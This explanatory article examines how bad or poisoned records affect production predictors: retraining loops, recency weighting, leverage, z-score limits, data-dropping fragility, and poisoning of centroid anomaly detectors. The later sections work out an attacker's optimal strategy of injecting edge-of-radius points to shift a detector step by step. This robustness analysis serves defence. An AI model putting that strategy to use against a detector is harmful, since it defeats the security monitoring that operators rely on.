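# Robustness of learned predictors to poisoned or erroneous records in production data streams

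## How production predictors learn from recent records, and how records go wrong

Many companies run statistical models that predict events in their own business, such as whether a visitor will click an advertisement, whether a payment is fraudulent, or how long a computing job will run. These models learn from examples, and the easiest examples to get are the records that the running system already logs. The system keeps generating these records and its models keep learning from them, so together the records are called a production data stream. Some of them are bad records, meaning that they are inaccurate, whether through an attack or by accident. A predictor is robust to the extent that its predictions stay close to what they would have been without the bad records.

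Suppose a computing service tells customers, when they submit a job, how many minutes it will take. The service predicts this from each customer's own logged jobs, which number in the thousands for large customers and about ten for small ones.

*Look Before You Launch* (Askari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes LEAP, a system at Meta that predicts how fast a machine learning training job will run, in samples per second, on each available type of hardware. LEAP handles about 25,000 job attempts on an average day, spread over some 660 kinds of model. Most kinds are rare. On one day the 560 least frequent kinds together made up 22% of attempts, an average of roughly ten attempts each.

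### The retraining loop

Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, set out the loop that Meta's prediction systems follow. For the job service it would run like this:

1. A customer submits a job, and the current model predicts 40 minutes.
2. The service logs the prediction and the facts behind it, and adds the true duration once the job has finished.
3. Every few hours or days a retraining program takes the latest batch of records, puts a small part of it aside (the hold-out), and fits a new model to the rest.
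4. The program compares the new model's predictions with the logged outcomes in the hold-out.
5. If the errors are small enough, the new model replaces the old one, and its predictions go into the next batch.

Every night, LEAP trains a model on the last 30 days of data, about 750,000 attempts, and scores it on the most recent day. It then moves a pointer so that the programs that launch jobs use the new model without code changes. The pipeline drops rows with missing or zero throughput but does not remove outliers or clip extreme values.

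Teams seem to choose how often to retrain mostly by habit. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 machine learning engineers, whose schedules ranged from hourly to every few months. None of them reported a scientific procedure for choosing the interval, and one described the choice as "finger to the wind". *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) reports that few research papers address the question directly. Outcomes can also arrive long after predictions. An engineer at a small finance company told the interviewers that feedback always came at least two weeks late. By contrast, Cursor, which makes an AI coding assistant, uses its users' interactions to train its model and says it produces a new version every five hours.

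### Why the hold-out test can pass a damaged model

Step 4 can miss an error that affects the whole batch, because the hold-out comes from the same batch as the training data. Suppose a software update makes the job service log durations in seconds instead of minutes. The new model learns to predict about 2,400 for a typical job. The durations recorded in the hold-out are also about 2,400, so the errors are small and the model passes. The next customer then sees an estimate of 2,400 minutes for a 40-minute job.

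Shankar and colleagues give the example of a mobile app whose logging breaks, so that the values computed from its logs turn into blanks or −1 until an engineer repairs the fault. At Meta and many other organisations, the repair often takes longer than the interval between retrainings, so at least one new model may have learned from the broken values and passed a test that was also full of them. The repair can also cause errors. If a release of the Facebook app ships without working audio, the ranking models retrain on audio signals that no longer mean what they did. When the sound comes back, their predictions go wrong a second time because the models have adapted to the fault.

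Taking the hold-out from a later day, as LEAP does, helps only if the fault has ended by then. A fault that began on the hold-out day would make a healthy model look bad.

A second weakness, wherever the hold-out comes from, is that common kinds of job dominate LEAP's score, which is the share of all attempts whose predicted speed falls within 20% of the measured speed. If a new model got every attempt of one average rare kind wrong, the score would fall by about 0.04 percentage points at most, well within the ordinary night-to-night variation, which Askari and colleagues put at one or two points. The overall score also won't reveal a model that is badly wrong only about a customer with ten jobs.

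Engineers use other checks alongside this test. Several of the organisations in the interview study release a new model to a small share of users first and widen the release in stages, and many engineers add failures from live use to their validation sets. Both practices provide evidence from outside the training batch, but they take time and someone has to review the results. Meta also built a system that checks the batch itself before retraining.

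### Drift, and the case for recent data

Operators often avoid learning from a very long history, even though it can make a few bad records harmless, because of drift, a real change over time in the process that generates the data. For example, when a customer of the job service moves to larger files or rewrites a slow program, last year's durations no longer help predict new ones.

In online advertising the effect shows within days. Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *X-split Argus*, froze a model that predicts clicks and tested it at increasing intervals after its last training record. The model beat the previous production system by 0.81% on their error measure. The frozen copy lost about 0.05 percentage points of that advantage per day, even though the user histories it took as input stayed up to date. At that rate the advantage would be gone in a little over two weeks, though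 the test covered gaps of only zero to four days. The company now fine-tunes the model every day on the latest three days of data.

Job durations drift too. *The Case for Task Sampling based Learning for Cluster Job Scheduling* (2021) used records from three production computing clusters to argue that history is not a stable predictor of how long a job will run. A leading history-based predictor had median errors of 36.57%, 21.39% and 71.56% on the three clusters. Running a few of a job's own tasks first and extrapolating from their run times cut the median errors to 18.98%, 13.68% and 51.84%.

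But training only on recent data also means training on less data, which works against the benefit of recency. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) provides the clearest figures, using 191,939 headlines from the news site HuffPost, published between February 2012 and December 2017. The task is to predict which of 41 categories a headline appeared under. For each of the last 35 months, Wang and Feizi trained a classifier only on the months just before it, and varied how many months they included.

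| Category | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All headlines | 54.09% | 53.77% | 53.47% | 53.15% |
| WORLD NEWS | 59.00% | 46.59% | 36.79% | 25.56% |
| POLITICS | 62.13% | 57.52% | 55.36% | 53.96% |
| TRAVEL | 52.30% | 56.65% | 59.46% | 62.26% |
| COLLEGE | 42.30% | 49.30% | 51.68% | 57.28% |

The length of the training period makes almost no difference to accuracy on the whole collection, but it matters for individual categories. When the classifier learns from a year of headlines instead of a month, its accuracy on WORLD NEWS falls by more than half, while its accuracy on TRAVEL rises by ten points. Wang and Feizi attribute the loss to drift and the gain to having more data. Part of the drift is probably editorial, since most categories appear in only some of the months, and a long training period may then contain many headlines from categories that the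 site had stopped using. No single length suits every category. One month gives the best overall score here, but an operator who chooses it leaves the classifier with few examples of TRAVEL and COLLEGE.

### Three forms of recency weighting

Recency weighting gives newer records more influence than older ones. Let $y_t$ be the duration of a customer's latest finished job and $\hat{y}_{t+1}$ the predicted duration of the next one.

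The simplest form is a window, a fixed number or period of latest records. With a window of $n$ jobs and a plain average,

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=t-n+1}^{t} y_i .$$

Each of the $n$ jobs in the window has weight $1/n$, and older jobs have weight zero. LEAP's window is 30 days. Some predictors use far shorter windows, such as one reported in *Predictive Performance Modeling for Distributed Computing using Black-Box Monitoring and Machine Learning* (2018) that averages the runtimes of the same user's last two jobs.

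An exponentially weighted average has no sharp edge. It mixes the newest record with the previous estimate:

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = \alpha\, y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{y}_t , \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1 .$$

Expanding the formula gives a record $k$ steps older than the newest a weight of $\alpha(1-\alpha)^k$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the newest job counts for 20% of the estimate, the one before it for 16%, and the tenth newest for under 3%. Operating systems textbooks have long used this rule to estimate how long a program will occupy the processor. The scheduler in *A Smallest-Need-First Job Scheduling Framework with Adaptive Optimization of Idle Node Counts* (2026) still uses it, applying it to the ratio between the time a job took and the time its owner requested, assuming that this ratio changes slowly.

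Shafin and Ahmed (2026), in *Leakage-Safe and Scheduler-Aware Machine Learning for Grid Job Runtime Prediction*, compared an exponentially weighted average of each user's past runtimes with a plain median, using 347,611 jobs from a French computing grid. When they drew the test jobs at random, so that a user's history could run almost up to the job being predicted, the weighted average was off by 8,847 seconds on average and the median by 18,391. When they tested on the latest fifth of the jobs and ended the histories where that fifth began, the weighted average was off by 31,659 seconds and the median by 27,016. In this comparison, recency weighting helped only while fresh records kept coming in, so an operator who uses it has a strong reason to admit new records quickly.

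The third form suits models with many adjustable numbers, or parameters, where no simple average exists. Write $\theta_t$ for the parameters, $z_t$ for the newest record and $\ell$ for the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts that record. The update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta_t; z_t) ,$$

a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If $\eta$ stays constant, each new record moves the model as readily as the first one did, and later steps gradually overwrite the effect of earlier ones. The link with the previous form is exact in the simplest case: if the model is a single number and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$, the update becomes $\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\theta_t + \eta y_t$, an exponentially weighted average with $\alpha = \eta$. Had the learning rate shrunk as $1/t$ instead, the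 result would be the plain average of everything seen so far. Recommender systems commonly update in this continual way, inheriting yesterday's parameters and adjusting them to newly logged behaviour, as *DIET* (2026) describes.

Real systems combine these forms, so one record can affect a prediction in more than one way. In LEAP, a finished job becomes a row of training data and also updates a stored summary of its job family (latest speed, running mean, spread and number of earlier runs), which the model reads as input when another job of that family comes in. The model relies heavily on this summary. When Askari and colleagues shuffled the running mean among jobs, accuracy dropped by 36.7 percentage points, more than when they shuffled any other input.

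### Erroneous and poisoned records

An erroneous record is a bad record caused by a fault, such as a logging bug, a duplicated row or a wrong unit. The −1 values from the broken mobile app and the job durations in seconds are both erroneous. A poisoned record is a bad record that someone inserted or altered in order to change a model. *Curie* (Laishram and Phoha, 2016) describes a login system that recognises people by traits such as their walk. Because people's habits change, the system stores new samples in a buffer and retrains on them. If an attacker adds mislabelled samples to the buffer, the system accepts some intruders as valid users after the next retraining. If the job service relies on a customer's software to report durations, someone with access to that customer's account might report 600 minutes for a job that took 20.

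The size of a value is weak evidence of which kind of record it is, or of whether the record is bad at all. In the French grid data, the median job ran for 2,658 seconds and the longest ran for 1,575,814 seconds, or about 18 days. A rule that discarded everything above a hundred times the median would have discarded that job. Drift causes the same difficulty, because the first records after a real change look just like the first records after a fault.

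Bad records are also too common for operators to treat each one as an emergency. Shankar and colleagues write that when each record has tens of thousands of input values, bugs have almost always corrupted some of those values, and that accuracy usually doesn't change if a corrupted value matters little to the model.

### What an attacker can do, and how much is bad

Work on poisoning usually assumes that an attacker can insert, and sometimes remove, a limited number of training records. Wang and Feizi also assume that the attacker cannot forge timestamps, which earlier work had mostly neglected. Papers differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. Laishram and Phoha assume complete knowledge of the model and its training data, but concede that real attackers are unlikely to have it.

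The bound on the number of records is the most doubtful of these assumptions. In the standard formulation, the attacker can make up to $\tau$ changes to the training set and succeeds if some such set of changes makes the model misclassify a chosen target. Wang and Feizi object that $\tau is often unknown, because one person can pose as many users or keep posting. They limit the attack in time instead of limiting the number of changes. Their attacker can insert records or remove them, for instance by blocking an upload, but only records that date from the period of the attack, so earlier records stay intact.

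Whether an attacker can misdate records depends on who sets the timestamps. They are trustworthy if the service stamps each record on arrival, and much less so if the customer's software does it. Even an attacker who cannot forge timestamps can choose when to send records, and if the predictor gives recent records more weight, a good time is just before retraining. None of these limits on attackers applies to faults. A bug can damage every record from one version of an app, including old records if the operator reprocesses the log, and a faulty clock can misdate records.

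The contamination fraction is the share of bad records among those used for a prediction. If $b$ of the $n$ records used are bad, it is $\varepsilon = b/n$. Its value therefore depends on which records are used. Suppose the job service holds a million records, 100 of them bad. Over the whole log, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01%. But if five of the 100 belong to a customer with ten logged jobs, $\varepsilon$ is 50% for that customer's predictions. If the five instead belong to a customer with 5,000 jobs, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, provided that the service uses all 5,000. If it uses only the last ten jobs, and the five bad ones are among them, $\varepsilon$ is 50% for the larger customer too.

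## Calculations of how far one bad record moves a prediction

The contamination fraction counts bad records, but the damage also depends on how wrong each one is and how much weight the predictor gives it. Many simple predictors are weighted averages of past outcomes,

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i w_i\, y_i ,$$

with weights that do not depend on the outcomes. Suppose the log should show $y_j$ for one record but shows $y_j + e$. Subtract the prediction from the correct log from the prediction from the faulty one. Every other term cancels, which leaves

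$$\text{shift} = w_j\, e .$$

The shift is the record's weight times its error. The shifts from several bad records add up, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

In a plain mean of $n$ records, each record has weight $1/n$. If the job service logs one duration 100 minutes too long, the mean of a customer's ten jobs moves by 10 minutes, and the mean of 1,000 jobs moves by 0.1 minutes. In an exponentially weighted average, a record's weight is $\alpha(1-\alpha)^k$ after $k$ newer records arrive. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the same error shifts the forecast by 30 minutes at first and by about 5 minutes after five correct records. The table gives the shift, in minutes, for four predictors.

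| Correct records since the bad one | Weighted average, α = 0.3 | Weighted average, α = 0.1 | Mean of last 10 | Mean of all records, the bad one being the 1,000th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 21.0 | 9.0 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.1 |

In each of the first three columns, the shifts over all later forecasts add up to 100 minutes, because the weights a record receives across those forecasts sum to 1. The choice of $\alpha$ or window length therefore determines whether customers get a few very wrong forecasts or many slightly wrong ones. In the mean of all records, each shift is tiny but never reaches zero, and the total passes 100 minutes after roughly 1,700 further jobs.

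An attacker, or a fault that duplicates rows, may add a record instead of altering one. An exponentially weighted average then moves by $\alpha(x - \hat{y})$, where $x$ is the new value and $\hat{y}$ is the estimate without it. In a window of fixed length, the new record also pushes out the oldest, $x_{\text{old}}$, so the mean moves by $(x - x_{\text{old}})/n$. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) gives both this rule and a second one for software that flags network traffic far from a running mean. The second rule moves the mean $c$ by $(x - c)/n$ with $n$ constant, so the software needs to store only the mean. This is an exponentially weighted average with $\alpha = 1/n$.

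The first record can affect a running average more than its age suggests, because the average needs a starting value and an obvious choice is the first outcome. That outcome has a weight of $(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$ after $n$ records. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the weight is still 37% after 100 jobs, so a 100-minute error in a customer's first job moves the forecast by 37 minutes. Movellan, in *A Quickie on Exponential Smoothing*, instead divides the weighted sum of outcomes by the sum of the weights so far, which cuts the first record's weight after 100 jobs to 0.6%.

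### Effective sample size

Operators need a way to compare a decay factor with a window. If records vary independently with variance $\sigma^2$, a weighted average has variance $\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2$, while a plain mean of $n$ records has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The two are equal when $n = 1/\sum_i w_i^2$, and this $n$ is the effective sample size. For an exponentially weighted average with a long history,

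$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{2k} = \frac{\alpha^2}{1-(1-\alpha)^2} = \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

This gives 5.7 records for $\alpha = 0.3$, 19 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and 199 for $\alpha = 0.01$. Even if a customer has 5,000 logged jobs, the forecast with $\alpha = 0.3$ is about as noisy as the mean of six jobs.

Values that high are not unusual. TIBCO's software manual *Exponential Smoothing* cites a 1985 review in which practitioners usually recommended an $\alpha$ below 0.30, but also a forecasting study in which values above 0.30 frequently gave the best forecasts.

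The effective sample size measures an average's noise, but understates how far one new bad record can move it. A plain mean of 19 records and a weighted average with $\alpha = 0.1$ are equally noisy, and their data has the same average age of nine records. But the newest record has a weight of 5.3% in the plain mean and 10% in the weighted average, so a bad newest record moves the weighted average almost twice as far.

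### Gradient steps

When a model is a single number, a gradient step on half the squared error gives the same update as an exponentially weighted average with $\alpha$ equal to the learning rate $\eta$. Kloft and Laskov's less computationally demanding rule is therefore also a gradient step, with a learning rate of $1/n$.

With more parameters, the weight of a record depends on which prediction is in question. Take a linear model that predicts a job's duration as $x^\top\theta$, where $x$ lists the job's inputs, such as its file size. For half the squared error, the step is

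$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,(y_t - x_t^\top \theta_t)\, x_t .$$

An error $e$ in $y_t$ moves the parameters by $\eta e x_t$, and so moves the prediction for a job with inputs $x_*$ by $\eta\,(x_*^\top x_t)\,e$. The bad record's weight is $\eta\, x_*^\top x_t$, which is large when both input vectors are large and point in similar directions, and zero when they are orthogonal.

By the same algebra, a later record with inputs $x_s$ multiplies the remaining parameter shift by $I - \eta x_s x_s^\top$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. This reduces only the part of the shift in the direction of $x_s$. Suppose the model has one parameter per customer, and the inputs are 1 for the customer who submitted the job and 0 for all others. A bad record from a small customer then keeps its full effect on that customer's predictions until that customer submits more jobs, even if a million jobs arrive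 from other customers first. For a neural network, the gradient of the prediction replaces $x$, and the calculation is only an approximation for small steps.

### Leverage in linear regression

When a program fits a linear regression to a whole batch at once by least squares, the predictions for the training records are again weighted averages of the outcomes. In matrix form $\hat{y} = Hy$ with $H = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$, where each row of $X$ holds one record's inputs. The diagonal entry $h_{ii}$ is the leverage of record $i$, its weight in its own prediction. The leverages sum to the number of fitted parameters $p$, so the average is $p/n$, but individual values can come close to 1. With one input and an intercept,

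$$h_{ii} = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_i - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})^2}.$$

Suppose a customer has run ten jobs, one on each file size from 1 to 9 gigabytes and one on a 30-gigabyte file. The 7-gigabyte job has a leverage of 0.10 and the 30-gigabyte job a leverage of 0.91. If the service logs the 7-gigabyte job's running time as 100 minutes too long, the model's prediction for 7-gigabyte jobs rises by 10 minutes. The same error on the 30-gigabyte job raises the prediction for 30-gigabyte jobs by 91 minutes. It also tilts the fitted line, which lowers the prediction for 1-gigabyte jobs by 13 or 14 minutes.

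An engineer who looks for large residuals, the gaps between logged and fitted outcomes, would probably miss the error on the big job. The error moved the fitted value by 91 minutes, so only the remaining 9 appear in the residual. An error $e$ changes the record's own residual by $(1-h_{ii})e$, so an error of a given size changes the residual least in the records that move the model most.

The weight-times-error rule does not apply to errors in the inputs, because they change the weights. If the service logs the 30-gigabyte file in megabytes, as 30,000, that record's leverage rises to almost exactly 1. The fitted line becomes nearly flat over ordinary file sizes, so the model predicts almost the same duration for all of them.

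### A fixed number or a fixed share of bad records

More data reduces the effect of bad records on a mean if their number stays fixed, but not if their share does. If $b$ of $n$ records are each too high by $e$, the plain mean rises by $(b/n)e$. Five job durations, each recorded as 100 minutes too long, raise the mean by 50 minutes in a log of ten jobs, by half a minute in a log of 1,000 and by 0.3 seconds in a log of 100,000. If the bad records are instead a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of the log, the mean rises by $\varepsilon e$ at every size. With the same 100-minute error and a 1% share, it rises by one minute whether the log holds a thousand jobs or a billion.

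An attacker with a limited number of accounts is closer to the case of a fixed number of bad records, while a bug in one version of an app that 1% of customers use is closer to a fixed share. If bad records err upwards and downwards at random, with a typical size of $e$, the errors partly cancel and the shift is only about $e\sqrt{\varepsilon/n}$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. With 1% bad records and 10,000 jobs, that is a tenth of a minute instead of a full minute. Errors from wrong units don't cancel this way, and neither do those from an attacker who wants a particular result. Experiments are needed to find out whether clean data dilute bad records in trained models as they do in a mean.

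Adding records does little to dilute a bad one if the predictor uses a constant $\alpha$ or a fixed window. Its effective sample size stops growing, so the newest record keeps the same weight as the log gets longer.

### Small windows

Suppose 1% of all records are bad, independently of each other, and each is 100 minutes too long. A window of ten records contains at least one bad record with probability $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%. About nine customers in ten get a correct forecast, and the rest get one that is at least 10 minutes too high, because each bad record adds a tenth of its error to the forecast. A window of 1,000 records almost certainly contains bad records, about ten on average, and its forecast is usually between half a minute and a minute and a half too high. The average error over all forecasts is one minute in both cases, so this measure doesn't distinguish the two predictors.

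In a system with many small groups, at least one group nearly always has a bad record. If each of the 560 rare kinds of training job at Meta had ten attempts in a day, and 1% of all attempts had bad records, about 54 kinds would have at least one bad record.

The assumption that bad records occur independently is optimistic, because a logging bug that lasts an afternoon affects consecutive records. A customer who ran ten jobs that afternoon has a window full of bad ones. When bad records cluster like this, the same number of them affects fewer windows but does more harm in each.

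### The limit on z-scores

Small samples also make bad records harder to detect. A common check computes each record's z-score, its distance from the sample mean divided by the sample's standard deviation, and flags any record that scores above 3. Shiffler showed in 1988 that the largest possible z-score among $n$ records is $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$. For ten records that is 2.85, so the check cannot flag any of them.

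A bad record inflates the standard deviation used to detect it. Take nine jobs of 40 minutes and one that the service logs as $40 + e$, where $e$ is positive. The mean rises by $e/10$, so the bad record lies $0.9e$ above it. The standard deviation, with the usual divisor $n-1$, is $e/\sqrt{10}$, or about $0.316e$. The bad record is therefore about 2.85 standard deviations above the mean, however large $e$ is. A rule that flags records more than three standard deviations from the mean needs at least 11 records before it can flag any, and a four-deviation rule needs at least 18.

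Engineers at the storage company EMC ran into this limit in operational data. Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, examined how busy each disk was in more than 45,000 groups of 14 disks, looking for disks that were wearing out. The z-scores stopped abruptly at 3.474. The team that supplied the data put this down to physical constraints, but 3.474 is $13/\sqrt{14}$. Chamness and Traylor also proved that with $k$ outliers the limit falls to

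$$\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(n-k)}{nk}} .$$

Two equally abnormal disks in a group of 14 can each be at most 2.36 standard deviations from the group mean. By the same formula, a rule that flags records at least four standard deviations from the mean can detect five equal outliers only if there are at least 86 records in total. The paper's worked example gives 55, apparently by mistake, since five equal outliers among 55 records can reach at most 3.13.

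The fixed threshold is partly at fault. NIST, the US standards institute, describes an outlier test that uses the same ratio but compares it with a critical value that depends on the sample size. For ten records at the usual 5% significance level, that value is about 2.29, so the test would flag the bad job above. StatPoint's *Outlier Identification* (2005) instead recommends leaving each record out of the mean and standard deviation used to judge it, especially in small samples.

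Leaving out the record being tested works when only one record is bad. If two of a customer's ten jobs have the same wrong value, each is in the sample used to score the other, and both score 2.67. Statisticians call this masking, and it affects median-based estimates less.

### How few records a conclusion can rest on

An analyst can overturn a result by dropping real records, without inventing any values. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, ask how few observations an analyst would have to drop from a study to reverse its conclusion. Trying every subset is impractical, because 400 records contain over a billion subsets of four, which would take more than 33 years to test at one second each. Their method instead gives every record a weight of 1 and calculates how fast the estimate changes as each weight shrinks. It then drops the records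 whose removal should move the estimate most in the desired direction, and refits the model to check the result.

In a linear regression, a record's influence on its own prediction is its leverage times its residual. This is close to the weight-times-error rule, with the residual in place of the unobserved error.

One case Broderick and colleagues examined is a trial in Mexico of microcredit, small loans to poor households. The regression compared business profits between households with and without better access to loans, using data from 16,561 households. Better access appeared to lower profit by 4.55 dollars per two weeks, with a standard error (the estimate's typical random variation) of 5.88. When the researchers dropped one household, the estimate became a gain of 0.40 dollars and the standard error fell to 3.19. When they dropped 15, the estimate became a statistically significant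 gain of 7.03 dollars.

The change of sign means little, since the original estimate was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on the standard error is more striking, because one household in 16,561 accounted for almost half of it. The regression compares two group means, so the household's weight was one divided by the size of its group. If the two groups were about equal in size, the household's recorded profit or loss must have differed from its group's average by about 41,000 dollars to move the estimate by 4.95.

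Statistically significant results can be fragile too. In a study of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, dropping about 100 of roughly 22,000 respondents reversed the sign of most of the estimated health effects. Other results were more robust. Reversing one estimate of a cash-transfer programme's effect on poor Mexican households required dropping 697 households, or 6.6% of the sample.

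Larger samples do not reduce this kind of fragility if the dropped share stays fixed. When influence follows a bell curve, dropping the most influential 1% of records moves a mean by about 0.027 standard deviations at any sample size. For job durations with a standard deviation of 60 minutes, that is 1.6 minutes. The usual 95% margin of error shrinks as the sample grows, and it is smaller than that shift beyond about 5,400 records. A narrow margin of error therefore does not show that a result would hold if a few well-chosen records were dropped.

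Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two AI models. Dropping two of 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first. In both dropped votes, the second-place model, a version of GPT-4, had lost to a model ranked below 40th. This version of GPT-4 had taken part in more comparisons than any other model, so a small sample did not cause the change. The ranking from MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, was much more robust. Changing its top model required dropping 92 of 3,355 votes.

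These are worst cases, because the search picks the records after seeing the result. A random fault would rarely hit those two votes. The search can also miss fragile results because it adds up the influence of single records, and *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) identifies cases in which masking interferes with it. The search can therefore prove that a conclusion is fragile, but not that it is safe. Even a result that survives the search may fail when a bad record introduces a far larger value, because dropping records can only remove existing values.

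How much a small shift matters depends on how the operator uses the prediction. A customer won't notice a forecast that is 0.1 minutes too long. If a program sends each job to the machine with the shorter predicted time, the same 0.1 minutes can change the choice, but only when the two predictions are nearly tied. The wrong choice then usually makes the job only slightly slower. In a ranking with a prize for first place, however, a small shift between nearly tied entries can change who gets the prize.

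## Theorems on repeated injection into short and long memories

The calculations so far treat bad records as a fixed set of errors. An attacker who can keep sending records has a further advantage, because each record the system accepts changes which records it will accept next.

Suppose the job service ignores any reported duration more than 30 minutes away from the customer's current average, which is 40 minutes over ten jobs. An attacker who wants to raise the average to 190 minutes can't report 190, but can report 70. If the service uses an exponentially weighted average with $\alpha = 0.1$, the average rises to 43, and the service will now accept 73. Each further report adds another 3 minutes, so 50 reports bring the average to 190. If the service uses a plain mean of all records, 50 reports chosen the same way bring the average only to about 92, because each report has less weight than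 the one before.

### The detector and the attacker

Kloft and Laskov analysed this attack on software that detects unusual network traffic. The software represents each piece of traffic as a list of numbers, or a point in a high-dimensional space. It takes the mean of the points in its memory as the centre of normal traffic and accepts a new point if it lies within a distance $r$ of that centre. It updates the centre after every accepted point and discards rejected points. The radius $r$ stays fixed because operators usually set it by hand after looking at false alarms, and because an attacker could also poison a learned radius.

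The attacker wants the detector to accept a harmful point $A$ that lies outside the radius. He can add points but cannot change or delete existing ones, and he knows the algorithm, the data and the current centre. Kloft and Laskov justify assuming this knowledge by arguing that security should not depend on secrecy, and that anyone who can watch the same traffic can estimate the centre. They measure the attacker's progress by the displacement $D$, the distance the centre has moved towards $A$, divided by the radius.

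At every step, the attacker's best move is to inject a point on the edge of the accepted region, exactly one radius from the current centre in the direction of $A$. Of all the points the detector would accept, this one pulls the mean furthest towards $A$.

### Logarithmic and linear progress

Suppose the detector starts with $n$ honest points and keeps everything. When the $k$-th attack point arrives, the memory grows to $n+k$ points, so the new point has weight $1/(n+k)$. It lies one radius away from the centre and therefore moves it by $1/(n+k)$ radii. After $i$ attack points,

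$$D_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{1}{n+k} \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right).$$

The inequality holds because each term is smaller than the area under the curve $1/x$ between $n+k-1$ and $n+k$. Solving for $i$ shows that the attacker needs at least $n(e^{D}-1)$ points, which grows exponentially with the desired displacement. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) traces the analysis of this detector to work by Nelson in 2005 and by Nelson and Joseph in 2006.

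Kloft and Laskov's main addition was the case of a memory that stays at $n$ points. In its simplest version each new point always has weight $1/n$, so every attack point moves the centre by $1/n$ radii and

$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}.$$

The table gives the approximate number of attack points needed when $n = 1{,}000$.

| Displacement, in radii | All data kept | Memory fixed at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
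| 1 | 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,390 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 147,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 22 million | 10,000 |

Keeping all data greatly increases the number of points an attacker must inject to cause a large displacement, but hardly changes the number needed for a small one. It also prevents the detector from following drift. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large fixed memory as a compromise. The operator would need a memory of about 29,500 points for a displacement of five radii to require 147,000 injected points.

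The theorems assume an update after every record. If a system retrains in batches instead, every point it accepts between two retrainings must lie within one radius of the old centre, so an attack that pushes steadily in one direction moves the centre at most one radius per retraining. If the detector retrains nightly, moving the centre five radii takes at least five nights, however many points the attacker can send.

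### Why the choice of which record to remove does not help

A detector with a fixed memory must remove something whenever it accepts a new point. The formula $i/n$ is exact for the exponentially weighted average with $\alpha = 1/n$, which Kloft and Laskov call average-out because it in effect removes the current mean. The attacker's early points fade, but the centre does not drift back. The attacker places each new point relative to the current centre, so he never has to repeat the earlier work.

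Removing a random point gives the same result on average, because a randomly chosen point lies, on average, at the mean.

Removing the oldest point produces an ordinary window, a case Kloft and Laskov argue only by analogy with average-out. The attacker knows in advance which point will leave, and so can still plan the best attack. But a window is worse for the operator than average-out. Once attack points fill it, the centre is the average of the last $n$ points, each of which lay one radius ahead of the centre when it arrived. If the centre moves $v$ radii per $n$ points, those earlier centres lie on average $v/2$ radii behind the present one. The one-radius lead must offset this lag, so $v/2 = 1$ and the centre moves two radii per $n$ points, twice the average-out speed. This is consistent with the window's smaller effective sample size, $n$ against $2n-1$. With $n = 1{,}000$, moving the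 centre five radii takes about 2,700 points instead of 5,000.

Removing the new point's nearest neighbour looks more promising. If the attacker's point replaces one that was already close to it, the mean barely moves. How well this works depends on how close the nearest neighbour is, and in many dimensions even the nearest neighbour is far away. In Kloft and Laskov's simplified version of the geometry, $n$ small balls of equal size fill the accepted region, one around each stored point. Each ball has $1/n$ of the region's volume. Volume grows as the $d$-th power of the radius in $d$ dimensions, so each small ball has a radius of about

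$$r\, n^{-1/d}.$$

The attacker can shift one stored point by roughly this distance. For $n = 100$, the distance is 10% of the detector's radius in two dimensions, 56% in eight and 95% in a hundred.

Kloft and Laskov simulated the attack with 100 stored points, 500 attack points and between 2 and 100 dimensions. Progress was linear in every case and faster with more dimensions. With the most dimensions, the nearest-out rule did even worse than average-out. The simplified geometry does not explain this, since it predicts a speed just below that of average-out. Increasing the dimensions beyond $n$ does not help the attacker further, because his best point always lies in the space spanned by the stored points and the direction of attack.

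### The limit when honest traffic continues

So far the attacker has sent every record. Suppose instead that each arriving record comes from him with probability $\nu$ and is honest otherwise, and that honest records average out at the original centre. Under average-out, his record moves the centre forward by $1/n$ radii. An honest record pulls it back by $D/n$ on average, since the centre is now $D$ radii away from where honest traffic lies. The expected change per record is therefore

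$$\frac{\nu - (1-\nu)D}{n}.$$

The pull grows with the displacement until it cancels the push, at

$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

The expected displacement approaches this value and never exceeds it. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by about 0.05 radii, one with 20% by 0.25 radii, and one with half the traffic by one radius. If $A$ lies further outside the accepted region than this limit, more time does not help the attacker.

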